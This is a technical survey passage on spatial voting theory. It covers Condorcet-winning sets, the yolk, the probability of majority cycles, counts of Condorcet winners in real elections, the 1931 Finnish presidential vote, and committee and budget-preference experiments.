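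Two representatives are enough for this town. Suppose it elects the residents at (1, 5) and (6, 3). A challenger needs the votes of all three other residents, so it must be less than 5 blocks from (4, 7) and less than 4 blocks from (9, 2). Those two homes are 10 blocks apart, so no location is close enough to both.

De Azevedo and Hennebelle prove that three representatives are always enough in the plane under city-block and largest-coordinate distance, even if the challenger can stand anywhere. Under city-block distance, the voters who prefer a challenger to a given member of the group all live strictly to one side of that member, either north, south, east or west. The smallest rectangle with north–south and east–west sides that contains every voter who prefers the challenger to all the members therefore contains no member. So it is enough to find three voters such that every rectangle of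 this kind containing more than half the electorate contains at least one of them.

De Azevedo and Hennebelle prove that three voters can be chosen so that every rectangle containing more than half the voters contains at least one of the three. They divide the map into a four-by-four grid, with a quarter of the voters in each row and each column. A rectangle with more than half the voters must contain the point where the two middle lines cross, because otherwise it would lie on one side of a middle line and contain at most half the voters. If it does not contain a chosen voter north-west of this point, it must therefore lie entirely to the south or east of that voter. The proof considers six cases, depending on which of the four central cells are empty.

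The table gives the largest share of voters that a challenger can win against a well-chosen group, according to the best proofs so far.

| Size of the group | Any election | Voters choosing among themselves, city-block distance in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 46.5% |

With Euclidean distance, a single representative chosen from among the voters can lose every vote but their own to a challenger who may take any position. If the voters are at the corners of a convex polygon, then whichever voter is chosen, some point is closer to all the other voters.

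### What a winning group guarantees

A Condorcet-winning set also limits the total distance from voters to their nearest member. Peters shows that if at most a share α of voters prefer any one outsider to every member of the set, this total is at most (1 + α)/(1 − α) times the total for the best single candidate. The factor is 3 for a set that only just qualifies (α = 1/2), the same as for a Condorcet winner, and about 2.74 for the five candidates with α = 0.465. Having five candidates instead of one improves the bound only modestly, but the bound holds for all distances consistent with the ballots.

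Song and colleagues object that the definition is too easy to satisfy when the group is large. If a conference accepts twenty papers, a rejected author learns little from knowing that most reviewers preferred at least one of them. They propose that each voter compare the outsider with their t-th favourite member instead of their favourite. With t = 2 and a majority threshold, some elections need a group of at least five, and 19 members are always enough. As t grows, the necessary size approaches 2t, so the test becomes whether a majority of voters prefer the outsider to the member they rank in the middle of the group.

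The definition also does not ensure that members work well together. It suits choosing library branches better than choosing a council, since a resident can just use the nearest branch, while a council has to agree on one decision.

### Comparing proposals only with the status quo

Shapiro and Talmon (2026), in *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces*, compare each proposal with the status quo instead of holding contests between proposals. Each member submits an ideal point, which also counts as a proposal. Members may then add other proposals, which can come from discussion, an optimisation program or an AI mediator. A member's gain from a proposal is how much closer it is to their ideal point than the status quo is. A proposal qualifies if at least a share σ of the members would gain from it, where σ is at least one half. The group adopts the qualifying proposal with the highest score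 and keeps the status quo if none qualifies. In the main version with σ = 1/2 and an odd number of members, the score is the median of the members' gains.

Suppose five members of a cooperative want commission rates of 10, 15, 18, 22 and 25 per cent, and the current rate is 20. The median gains from these proposals are −6, −1, 2, −2 and −5 percentage points, so the rate becomes 18. When the options lie on a line and the number of members is odd, this version of the rule always leads to the median. It is also quick to compute, even when the options are committees or rankings, because it scores only the proposals made and not every possible option.

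The rule can pass over a Condorcet winner because it compares the size of gains. Suppose the library is 20 kilometres east of the centre in the earlier example of a town with one voter at the centre and one voter 10 kilometres away in each compass direction. Moving the library to the centre, the strict Condorcet winner, produces a median gain of 12.4 kilometres. Moving it to a site 3 kilometres north of the centre produces a median gain of 15.4 kilometres. The rule adopts the northern site, although it would lose to the centre by four votes to one.

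Shapiro and Talmon prove that, in any metric space, proposals cannot cycle under their rule, because each proposal has a single numerical score. The proof holds the status quo fixed, but they also specify that an adopted proposal becomes the new status quo. The proof therefore does not cover a series of adoptions like McKelvey's chains, in which each proposal faces only the option currently in force.

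Three voters are enough to produce a cycle again. For example, A, B and C could live at the corners of a triangle with sides of 8 kilometres and vote on three sites, one on each side of the triangle.

| Site | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road from A to B | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| On the road from A to C | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| On the road from B to C | 7 | 5 | 3 |

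If the library is on the road from A to B, moving it to the site on the road from A to C saves A and C 2 kilometres each, so the proposal qualifies with a score of 2. None of the voters' own homes qualifies. A second move, to the site on the road from B to C, then saves B and C 2 kilometres each. A third move, back to the original site, saves A and B 2 kilometres each.

Better proposals would not prevent the cycle. A higher-scoring move from the first site would have to save two voters more than 2 kilometres each. To do that for A and C, the new site would have to be less than 3 kilometres from A and less than 5 from C, which is impossible because they live 8 kilometres apart. The other two pairs would need a site even closer to them, so no higher-scoring move exists. The cycle therefore continues even if the members always find the highest-scoring proposal.

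Discounting distances does not necessarily stop the cycle either. With β = 0.8, the centre of the triangle is a β-plurality point, so a library there would stay. But each move in the cycle still wins the votes of its two supporters, because it cuts their distances to three fifths and five sevenths of what they were, both below 0.8. From any of the three sites, only one voter's distance would fall enough for that voter to support a move to the centre.

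In the Euclidean plane, requiring more than two thirds of the members to approve each change prevents cycles. In Shapiro and Talmon's example, five freelancers divide a budget among three items, a two-dimensional choice, and later raise the threshold from one half to three fifths. This has no effect, because both thresholds require three votes when there are five members. Their ideal budgets do not satisfy Plott's condition, so every budget they adopt would still lose to another. A threshold of four votes would rule out cycles.

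## How often a Condorcet winner exists

The guarantees in the last section must hold for every electorate, so an ordinary electorate may have a Condorcet winner even when they don't guarantee one. To find out how often this happens, researchers can place ideal points at random and calculate the probability of a winner, or count winners in real elections. The answer depends mainly on whether voters may choose any point or only from a list. In the Euclidean plane, a large random electorate almost never has a Condorcet winner if voters may choose any point, but almost always has one if they choose among a handful of candidates.

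### Random voters and free choice

A Condorcet winner always exists on a line. With three or more voters whose ideal points are random, the probability of a winner is zero in three or more dimensions, and also in the plane if the number of voters is odd. This is because a winner requires an exact alignment of the ideal points, as in Plott's condition.

Tovey (2010), in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, found an upper bound on the probability that a Condorcet winner exists when an even number of voters, at least six, have ideal points in the plane. The bound assumes that the ideal points are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that no single line has a positive probability of containing one.

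1. No three of the lines that join pairs of ideal points will meet anywhere except at an ideal point. A winner must therefore be some voter's ideal point v.
2. Draw a vertical line through v. Neither side may hold more than m voters, so v must be one of the two middle ideal points from west to east. The chance of this is 2 in 2m, or 1/m.
3. Turn the line through half a circle about v. Each time it crosses an ideal point, a voter changes sides. Neither side may ever hold more than m voters, so the two arms of the line must take turns at crossing. The m − 1 voters on the smaller side therefore divide the other side into m sectors, each of which must contain exactly one voter. The chance of this is at most m!/mᵐ, its value when all the sectors are equally likely.
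4. Any given voter's ideal point is therefore a winner with probability at most (1/m)(m!/mᵐ). There are 2m voters, so the chance that any winner exists is at most 2m!/mᵐ.

| Voters in the plane | Chance of a winner under free choice |
|---|---|
| 4 | Certain |
| 6 | At most 44% |
| 8 | At most 19% |
| 10 | At most 7.7% |
| 12 | At most 3.1% |
| 20 | At most 0.07% |

Tovey reports about 2 per cent for 12 voters, but the formula gives 3.1 per cent. The limit is the same whether the voters cluster in two camps or spread evenly over a square.

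### The yolk

The yolk, which appeared in the proof of McKelvey's theorem, is the smallest ball that touches or crosses every median hyperplane. Its radius r measures how close an electorate comes to having a Condorcet winner, which the probabilities above do not measure. With an odd number of voters, r is zero exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

With an even number of voters, r can be positive even though a winner exists. In the earlier example of two voters who want tax rates of 10 and 30 per cent, every rate between them is a median, so the yolk has a radius of 10. *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (2024) shows that a shortcut for computing the yolk can put its centre arbitrarily far from the true position, even with an odd number of voters in the plane. The shortcut uses only the median hyperplanes that pass through as many ideal points as there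 are dimensions.

Suppose an odd number n of voters, at least three, live at equal intervals on a circle 10 kilometres from the centre of town. The median lines farthest from the centre pass through two homes that are almost opposite each other, and the radius of the yolk is 10 sin(90°/n) kilometres. The radius is 5 kilometres for three voters, 3.1 for five and 0.16 for 101. No site is a Condorcet winner, however many voters there are. But with 101 voters, the centre loses only to sites within about 310 metres of it, and only by 51 votes to 50.

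Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, proved that with an odd number of voters in the plane, the radius of the yolk is at most half that of any circle containing all the ideal points. Three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle reach this limit. Under the same conditions, fewer than a quarter of the ideal points can lie inside the yolk, and even that many would require a very unusual arrangement.

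Random electorates do much better than these limits. Miller reports simulations by several researchers who drew ideal points in the plane from uniform and normal distributions. Beyond about a dozen voters, the expected radius shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. With several hundred voters, it is about a quarter of its size in most small electorates.

Tovey (2010), in *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, proved that the yolk's radius tends to zero as the electorate grows, for odd and even electorates alike, if the population is centred. A population is centred if all its median hyperplanes pass through one point, as they do for a normal distribution or a population spread evenly over a rectangle. A population spread evenly over a triangle is not centred. If the triangle has equal sides of 10 kilometres, the population's yolk has a radius of about 350 metres,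 and the yolks of random samples do not shrink to zero as the samples grow.

Clusters of voters can also make the yolk larger. Miller compares two electorates of 435, the size of the US House of Representatives. In one, the ideal points are scattered and the yolk is tiny. In the other, 218 voters form a cluster on the left and 217 form one on the right. Most median lines pass through a small area between the clusters, but at least one runs down the inner edge of the larger cluster, so the yolk is much bigger and sits against that edge. If one voter moved from left to right, the yolk would jump to the other side. Yet in both electorates some point is unbeaten if a change needs 230 votes instead of 218, or 53 per cent, well below the 64 per cent in Caplin and Nalebuff's general result.

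### Almost a winner

A large electorate can therefore have a nearly unbeatable point but no Condorcet winner. An infinite, normally distributed population has a strict winner at its centre, but an odd number of voters drawn from it has none. In *A critique of distributional analysis in the spatial model* (2010), Tovey cites such discrepancies to criticise the use of infinite populations to study large finite ones.

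The size of the yolk determines how little it takes to make its centre c stable. Suppose voters support a rival only if it is closer to them than c by more than a threshold t. If t is at least r, no rival y can win a majority against c:

1. A voter cannot save more than the distance D between c and y, so D must be greater than t.
2. Everyone who saves more than t lies more than (D + t)/2 from c in the direction of y, which is more than t.
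3. If these voters were a majority, the median hyperplane at right angles to that direction would also be more than t from c. But every median hyperplane is within r of c.

In the town with 101 voters on a circle, a stable choice exists if nobody votes for a new site that saves them less than 160 metres. *The Instability of Instability* (Tovey, 1991) shows that when voters are drawn at random from a centred population, any positive threshold of this kind makes a stable choice almost certain once there are enough voters. If the population is not centred, the threshold must exceed the radius of the population's yolk. Tovey obtained similar results when new proposals must differ from the current choice by some minimum distance, and when only a discrete set of proposals is possible.

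Uncertainty about what voters want has the same effect as a threshold. *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019) replaces each ideal point with a ball and counts a voter as preferring y to x only if every point in the ball is closer to y than to x. For an odd number of voters, the smallest balls that leave some option unbeaten have the same radius as the yolk.

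In one model, voters support a rival only if it is closer to their ideal point by a certain proportion. Crès and Tvede, who proposed this model, also generated 1,000 electorates of each size, with ideal points placed at random on a circle. They measured how wide an angle voters could accept between the direction of a move and the direction of their ideal point before a rival could beat the centre. An angle α corresponds to a discount factor of β = sin α.

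| Voters on a circle | Average angle | Corresponding β | Middle 80% of electorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67° | 0.92 | 57° to 75° |
| 300 | 80° | 0.98 | 76° to 84° |

With 300 voters, the centre is typically stable if voters ignore improvements of less than about 2 per cent. The worst case in the plane is three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, where the threshold has to be 13 per cent. The mean of the ideal points does slightly better than the centre, with average angles of 72° and 82°.

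Adding dimensions helps in this setting. If ideal points fall at random on a sphere with very many dimensions, the directions from its centre to any two voters are almost at right angles. A move from the centre that favours all 51 members of a majority of 100 voters must be a compromise between 51 nearly perpendicular directions, at about 82° to each, so it can bring all of them at most about 1 per cent closer to their ideal points. With ten voters the figure is about 10 per cent, and with 1,000 about 0.1 per cent. These figures assume voters spread evenly around the sphere, and a few tight clusters would bring back the problems of small electorates.

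### Why a short list is different

When voters can choose any point in the space, an option is not a Condorcet winner if even a bare majority slightly prefers another point a few metres away. A short list of options seldom includes such a point.

Suppose the number of voters is odd and the yolk has centre c and radius r. If candidate x is at distance d from c and every other candidate is more than d + 2r from c, then x is the strict Condorcet winner. The bisector between x and any rival is more than r from c, with c on x's side. The median hyperplane parallel to the bisector is within r of c, so it also lies on x's side. A majority of voters are on that hyperplane or on the side of it away from the rival, and they all prefer x.

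In the town with voters on a circle, suppose five candidate sites are placed at random inside the circle. The table gives the chance that the site closest to the center is more than 2r closer to it than the next closest site, which is enough to make it the Condorcet winner.

| Voters on the circle | Yolk radius | Winner if any point is possible | Chance of a winner among five random sites |
|---|---|---|---|
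| 21 | 750 m | Never | At least 50% |
| 101 | 160 m | Never | At least 88% |
| 1,001 | 16 m | Never | At least 99% |

The true chances are higher, since a site can win with a smaller lead.

The effect is just as strong for randomly placed voters. Potthoff (2022), in *Radial Symmetry Does Not Preclude Condorcet Cycles*, uses three candidates at (1, 7), (3, −7) and (−9, 5) and an infinite population of voters, normally distributed around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 10 in each direction. In such a population, the candidate nearer the centre wins every pairwise vote. The third candidate, the farthest from the centre, gets 44 per cent against the second and 39 per cent against the first. If 1,001 voters are drawn at random from this population, a cycle can occur only if the third candidate beats one of the others, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 5,000. The same 1,001 voters would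 have no winner if any point could be a candidate.

Feld and colleagues cite 1978 simulations by Chamberlin and Cohen in which voters with normally distributed ideal points chose from a few candidates. A Condorcet winner existed always or nearly always.

Whether a Condorcet winner exists is harder to predict when there are many candidates. *Map of Elections* (2024) covers 480 elections, each with 100 voters and 100 candidates, simulated using many models. Of these, 264 had a strict Condorcet winner. Almost every election had one when voters and candidates were points in a cube with 3, 5, 10 or 20 dimensions, but only about half did when they were points on a line or in a square.

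The low figure for the line is entirely due to ties, since a line always has an unbeaten candidate. With 100 voters, a strict winner exists only if the two middle voters have the same nearest candidate, which has a chance of about 4/9 if all the points are spread evenly at random. In a square, there can be cycles as well as ties. In more dimensions, 100 candidates lie farther apart, which probably gives the most central one a clearer lead. Even elections without a strict winner usually came close. According to *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025), the best candidate scored at least 90 out of 99 in 449 of the 480 elections, with one point for each rival beaten.

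The results are very different if voters have no ideal points and pick a ranking at random. Pittel's *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) describes results by Robert May and Lisa Sauermann for this case. With three voters, the chance of a winner falls as one over the square root of the number of candidates, so a winner is about a tenth as likely with a hundred times as many candidates. With five voters, the chance falls faster.

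The results for short lists also depend on everyone using the same distance. Potthoff keeps the three candidates but spreads the voters evenly over a square with sides of length 20, centred on (0, 0). If everyone uses Euclidean distance, the first candidate wins. If half the voters care only about the first issue and half only about the second, the first candidate beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by 55 per cent to 45. In another example, there is a cycle even though only 12 per cent of voters care about one issue alone, but two of its three margins are below one percentage point.

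### Counting winners in real elections

Ranked ballots let researchers check every pairwise contest in a real election. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines the largest recent collection, with nearly 2,000 ranked-choice elections and more than 20,000 internet polls. Foley and Maskin (2025) gathered counts from several earlier studies, and Potthoff cites a 2014 survey by Adrian Van Deemen.

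| Collection | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish elections (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| Internet polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | 73.6% |
| US elections, no first-round majority (Foley and Maskin) | 185 | 183 |
| New South Wales elections, no first-round majority (Foley and Maskin) | 155 | 154 |
| Elections in British organisations (Foley and Maskin) | 87 | 87 |
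| Van Deemen's survey of elections and votes (Potthoff) | 265 | 240 |

Elections in which no candidate has a majority of first choices are the most informative, because a candidate with such a majority is automatically a Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin examined 340 elections without such a majority in the United States and New South Wales, and only three had no Condorcet winner. These were local contests for a city council seat in Minneapolis, a school board seat in Oakland and a mayor's office in New South Wales.

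Todd and Volić count an option as the winner only if it beats every rival, so a poll with a tie for first place has no winner. Ties are much more likely in a poll of a dozen friends than in a city election, which may partly explain the lower figure for internet polls. Potthoff notes that in Van Deemen's survey, votes by legislatures and similar bodies seem to lack a Condorcet winner more often than elections of candidates do. One possible reason is that legislators may vote tactically instead of by their true preferences.

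Cycles are also rare further down the rankings. Potthoff cites a 2019 poll in which 1,002 likely voters ranked 20 Democratic candidates for US president. None of the 1,140 possible trios of candidates formed a cycle. If voters had ranked the candidates at random, about 9 per cent of the trios, or roughly 100, would have formed one.

### Finland, 1931

In 1931, 300 electors chose the president of Finland from four candidates: Tanner (Social Democrat), Ståhlberg (Progressive), Kallio (Agrarian) and Svinhufvud (Conservative). The Swedish People's Party had no candidate, and its 25 electors split into two blocs. The preferences of all the electors were generally known.

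| Electors | Number | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 90 | Tanner, Ståhlberg, Kallio, Svinhufvud |
| Progressives | 52 | Ståhlberg, Kallio, Svinhufvud, Tanner |
| Agrarians | 69 | Kallio, Svinhufvud, Ståhlberg, Tanner |
| Conservatives | 64 | Svinhufvud, Kallio, Ståhlberg, Tanner |
| Swedish bloc 1 | 7 | Ståhlberg, Svinhufvud, Kallio, Tanner |
| Swedish bloc 2 | 18 | Svinhufvud, Ståhlberg, Kallio, Tanner |

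Tanner loses to each of the others by 210 votes to 90. Ståhlberg beats Kallio by 167 to 133, Kallio beats Svinhufvud by 211 to 89, and Svinhufvud beats Ståhlberg by 151 to 149. Svinhufvud became president by that last margin, although 211 electors preferred Kallio to him.

Votes based on distance along a line never form a cycle, so these rankings could not come from such distances. But language was also an issue in the election. Kallio, a Finnish nationalist who could not speak Swedish, was unacceptable to the Swedish-speaking electors. Potthoff therefore places everyone on a map with left and right on one axis and language on the other. Each of the four parties with a candidate has the same position as its candidate.

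Potthoff's main account lets the parties weigh the two issues differently, but his appendix shows that the cycle also appears if every elector gives squared differences on language twice the weight of squared left-right differences. This weighting is equivalent to using ordinary Euclidean distance on a map whose language axis is stretched by a factor of about 1.41. The distances on the stretched map are as follows.

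| Electors | To Tanner | To Ståhlberg | To Kallio | To Svinhufvud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Progressives | 4.0 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Agrarians | 6.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Conservatives | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Swedish bloc 1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Swedish bloc 2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

These distances reproduce all six rankings. If the language dimension has the same weight as the left-right dimension, or half as much, the 18 electors of the second Swedish bloc are closer to Kallio than to Ståhlberg. Kallio then beats Ståhlberg by 151 to 149 and is the Condorcet winner.

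If any point on the map could be a candidate, the weights would not affect whether an unbeaten point exists, because stretching a map does not change which voters a straight line can separate from the rest. The Social Democrats have a majority of the 300 electors with either the Agrarians (159 together) or the Conservatives (154 together). An unbeaten point would therefore have to lie both on the segment between the Social Democrats' and Agrarians' positions and on the segment between the Social Democrats' and Conservatives' positions. These segments meet only at the Social Democrats' position, which loses to the Progressives' position by 210 to 90, so no point is unbeaten.

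Potthoff chose the positions to fit the known rankings and calls them somewhat arbitrary. The map shows that two issues are enough to explain the cycle, but it isn't evidence that the electors thought in terms of these distances.

### What ballots cannot show

Ballots include only the candidates who ran. A Condorcet winner among four candidates may lose to a fifth person who never ran, so finding a Condorcet winner in every election would not show that one exists among all possible candidates. Foley and Maskin add that the voting rule affects who runs. None of the elections they report used a Condorcet rule, and different candidates might have run under one. Some voters may also have ranked candidates tactically.

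McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, note that voters often name only one candidate, and they analyse their data both as cast and after filling in the missing ranks by a proportional rule. This choice can determine whether there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose 40 voters name only A, 35 rank B first, C second and A third, and 25 rank C first, A second and B third. With the ballots counted as cast, A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 35 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40, so there is no Condorcet winner. But if 26 of the 40 voters who named only A prefer C to B and the other 14 prefer B to C, then C beats B by 51 to 49 and is the Condorcet winner.

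Ballots also do not reveal ideal points. With enough dimensions, distances can produce any set of rankings, so rankings alone cannot confirm that voters judge by distance. Sometimes, though, the rankings suggest a simple structure, such as a single left-right line. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, the candidates from left to right were Mary Peltola, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Foley and Maskin report that only about 4.5 per cent of ballots ranked Begich, the middle candidate, last. Begich was the Condorcet winner, although ranked-choice voting elected Peltola.

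A high frequency of Condorcet winners is much weaker evidence of such a structure, because one would expect it both when voters lie along a left-right line and when a large electorate is spread fairly evenly over several issues and chooses from a short list. Calculating the total distance from the voters to each candidate also requires knowing the voters' ideal points. McCune and Wilson note that a Condorcet winner can even have the largest total distance of any candidate, which pairwise vote counts would not reveal.

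## Experiments with committees and with individual preferences

Ballots rarely reveal voters' ideal points, but an experimenter can assign them. The experimenter pays each committee member more the closer the group's decision is to that member's assigned point. This lets the experimenter know everyone's preferences in advance and observe the outcome of majority voting. These experiments cannot show whether people rank options by distance when they aren't paid to, so researchers have used opinion polls and legislators' votes to study that question.

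### Five members and a blackboard

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, compared the decisions of small committees with the predictions of 16 theories. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, describes the design. Each of 65 five-person committees chose a point from a fine grid on a blackboard, with no labels to suggest what the two dimensions meant. Each member's payment was highest at an assigned ideal point and fell with distance from it. In one series, the payment fell faster in some directions than in others, so points of equal pay formed ellipses instead of circles.

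A committee started at a point that gave every member a low payment. Any member could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it. Members could keep proposing points until a majority voted to adjourn, and they were then paid according to the final point. They could discuss proposals but could not tell one another how much money they stood to gain.

Ferejohn, Fiorina and Weisberg (1978), in *Toward a Theory of Legislative Decision*, give the ideal points for one arrangement as (30, 52), (62, 109), (25, 72), (165, 32) and (39, 68). The last point is the Condorcet winner by Plott's balance condition, because it lies between the first two points and also between the next two. (One of the lines misses it by about 0.02 of a unit, too little to matter on the blackboard.)

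Forty committees used this arrangement, and seven of them chose the Condorcet winner exactly. Most of the others came close, especially when the payments were large. Ten further committees had elliptical payments and a winner at (61, 69). Three of them chose it exactly, and the average outcome was (60, 72). The Condorcet winner predicted the outcomes better than any of the rival theories, but the outcomes clustered around it, and committees could not be expected to choose it exactly.

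### Moving one member

Fifteen more committees had the same ideal points, except that one member's moved from (39, 68) to (51, 59). This 15-unit move destroys the balance, so there is no Condorcet winner, and by McKelvey's theorem a chain of majority votes can lead anywhere. Yet the outcomes stayed close together, though Ferejohn and colleagues report that they were somewhat more spread out than in comparable committees that had a winner. Palfrey notes that their variance was less than half that of the committees that had a winner but low payments.

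The ideal points make it possible to compare the average outcome with several notions of a centre:

| | With a winner | Without a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | (39, 68) | None |
| Average outcome | Very close to (39, 68) | (45, 62) |
| Centre of the yolk | (39, 68) | (45, 64) |
| Weber point | (39, 68) | (50, 60) |
| Mean of the ideal points | (64, 67) | (67, 65) |
| Midpoint between the two members farthest apart | (95, 52) | (95, 52) |

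Ferejohn and colleagues saw no obvious significance in the average, (45, 62), but it is only about 2 units from the centre of the yolk, compared with 22 units from the mean of the ideal points. The member at (165, 32) pulls the mean far to the right but had almost no such effect on the committees.

The yolk also helps explain why the outcomes did not wander. Its radius here is 7 units, so one vote can move the outcome at most 14 units farther from the yolk's centre. Getting from the centre to the ideal point of the member at (165, 32) would take at least nine votes. Ferejohn and colleagues observed that committees seldom voted on more than a few of the many proposals that could have beaten the current one before settling on an outcome.

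Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University independently ran eight committees in which no member's ideal point lay inside the figure formed by the others. These committees also had no Condorcet winner, and their outcomes also stayed near the middle. In both sets of experiments, though, the outcomes tended to fall around the very centre rather than in it, often on a line between two members' ideal points. This is possibly because any move from a point on that line takes at least one of the two members farther from their ideal point, so no majority that includes both would agree to it. Fewer majorities would therefore agree to replace a point on the line than a point on either side of it.

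### The uncovered set

The best-known explanation for central outcomes uses the uncovered set, which Miller introduced in 1980. This set contains every option that no rival covers, where covering an option means beating both it and everything it beats.

Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and that a fourth option, d, beats only b. Then a covers d, because a beats d and also beats b, the only option that d beats. Nothing covers a, b or c, so these three form the uncovered set. If there is a strict Condorcet winner, it covers every other option and is the only uncovered one.

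If there are no ties, an uncovered option x beats every other option either directly or in two steps. If y beats x without covering it, then x beats some option z that y does not beat. Since there are no ties, z beats y, so x beats an option that beats y. Feld, Grofman and colleagues use this property as the definition in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*. If a rival replaces an uncovered option, supporters of the uncovered option can bring it back in at most two votes. Members who look ahead therefore have little reason to propose a covered option.

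In a plane the uncovered set is hard to find by geometry. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) describes a computer search that lays a grid over the plane, checks every point against every point that beats it, and then repeats the search on a finer grid. Of the 15 committees without a Condorcet winner, 12 chose outcomes inside the estimated uncovered set and one chose an outcome very close to it, though nobody had computed the set when the committees met.

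Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, then tested the idea in experiments with committees of five and of 35. In the small committees, members sent anonymous messages by computer, and the computer chose at random who could make the next proposal. Members of the large committees used pen and paper and could communicate little or not at all. The researchers changed the uncovered set by moving one member's ideal point in the small committees and by moving a few members from one of two clusters to the other in the large ones.

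| Committees | Uncovered set as a share of the Pareto set | Outcomes inside it | Inside or within one grid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, first arrangement | 64% | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Five members, second arrangement | 18% | 17 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | – | 10 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | – | 10 of 22 | 13 of 22 |

The Pareto set, the convex hull of the ideal points, contained 101 of the 103 outcomes. If outcomes were spread evenly over it, about five of the 28 in the second row would fall in the uncovered set, but 17 did. The results from small committees therefore support the theory well. In the large committees, fewer than half of the outcomes were in the uncovered set, although many of the others were close to it.

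A rival prediction is that outcomes cluster around the strong point, the point that the fewest other points can beat. The uncovered set always contains it. Bianco and colleagues divided the plane into four quarters around the strong point. Quarters with more of the uncovered set got more outcomes, whereas all four should have got about the same number if only distance from the strong point mattered.

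Palfrey raises two objections to using the uncovered set to predict committee choices. The set is often such a large part of the Pareto set that it predicts little. When there is a Condorcet winner, the uncovered set shrinks to that one point, and most committees choose a different one. Their choices are also farther from it when payments are low, although scaling all payments down leaves every member's ranking, and therefore the uncovered set, unchanged.

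### Small gains, fairness and repeated decisions

Salant and Goodstein proposed in 1990 that committee members ignore gains below some threshold. Lower payments then make more outcomes stable, because fewer changes offer members a large enough gain to vote for them. This explains why payment size affects outcomes, which no theory based on rankings alone can do.

The threshold explanation is harder to separate from fairness. Palfrey describes an experiment by Eavey and Miller in which the option that should have survived under the voting rules differed from the one that gave everybody a reasonable payment. The committees chose the fair option eight times out of ten. Concern for one another's payments could explain this result, but so could a threshold. Salant and Goodstein estimated their threshold from a separate experiment and found that exactly two options in Eavey and Miller's design were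 stable at that threshold, the same two that the committees chose.

Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, varied how fair the available outcomes were while keeping the uncovered set in the same place. If the uncovered set alone explained the decisions, this variation should have had no effect. The results strongly favoured the view that members also care about others. The design separates fairness from the uncovered set much better than the early experiments did, because members in those experiments could not compare payments.

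Palfrey reports that committee outcomes still clustered near the Condorcet winner when payments depended on city-block distance, when members voted on one dimension at a time, and when committees had 23 to 45 members. Kormendi and Plott gave one member, the gatekeeper, the power to block proposals. Every successful majority must then include the gatekeeper, so the convex hull of its members' ideal points contains both the gatekeeper's ideal point and the Condorcet winner. No such majority can overturn a point on the segment between the two, and the outcomes fell close to that segment.

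Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, reused two of the 1978 arrangements but had each committee make many decisions with the same preferences. Outcomes moved away from the Condorcet winner as the experiment went on, possibly because members who meet again can take turns or repay favours. As in the original experiments, whether a Condorcet winner existed made no noticeable difference to behaviour.

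That last result is more consistent with the geometry than with a sharp division between stable and unstable electorates. Moving one ideal point by 15 units removes the Condorcet winner but moves the centre of the yolk by only 7 units. Members who overlook small gains, or who are tired of voting, would hardly notice the change.

### Choosing between imperfect budgets

In all these experiments, members ranked points by distance because their pay depended on it. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do so unprompted. An Internet panel company in Israel recruited the participants and aimed for a representative sample in each poll. Participants first divided a budget of 100 among three to five items, such as defence, education and health. They then saw pairs of other budgets, built around their own answer, and chose the better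 one in each pair.

Different distances can lead to different choices. Suppose someone's ideal budget is (50, 30, 20).

| Alternative | City-block distance | Euclidean distance | Smallest ratio to the ideal amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| (41, 30, 29) | 18 | 12.7 | 0.82 |
| (43, 40, 17) | 20 | 12.6 | 0.85 |
| (43, 26, 31) | 22 | 13.6 | 0.86 |

A different budget does best in each column. The last column uses the Leontief rule, which scores a budget by the item that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount, so a higher number is better.

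The main test compared these three rules and two others, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and cosine similarity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up the logarithms of the ratios between ideal and actual amounts, weighted by the ideal amounts. Cosine similarity treats two budgets as arrows from zero and measures the angle between them. Each of ten polls compared two of the five rules. A participant with a four-item budget saw ten pairs of budgets, chosen so that the two rules disagreed on every pair as clearly as possible. The ten polls had 708 participants.

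The counts that Amster and colleagues publish give the share of answers that each rule predicted correctly against each rival:

| Rule | Against city-block | Against Euclidean | Against Leontief | Against Kullback–Leibler | Against cosine | People who followed it in all ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-block | – | 23% | 73% | 33% | 31% | 36 of 334 |
| Euclidean | 77% | – | 72% | 35% | 41% | 65 of 250 |
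| Leontief | 27% | 28% | – | 19% | 30% | 21 of 255 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 67% | 65% | 81% | – | 48% | 64 of 254 |
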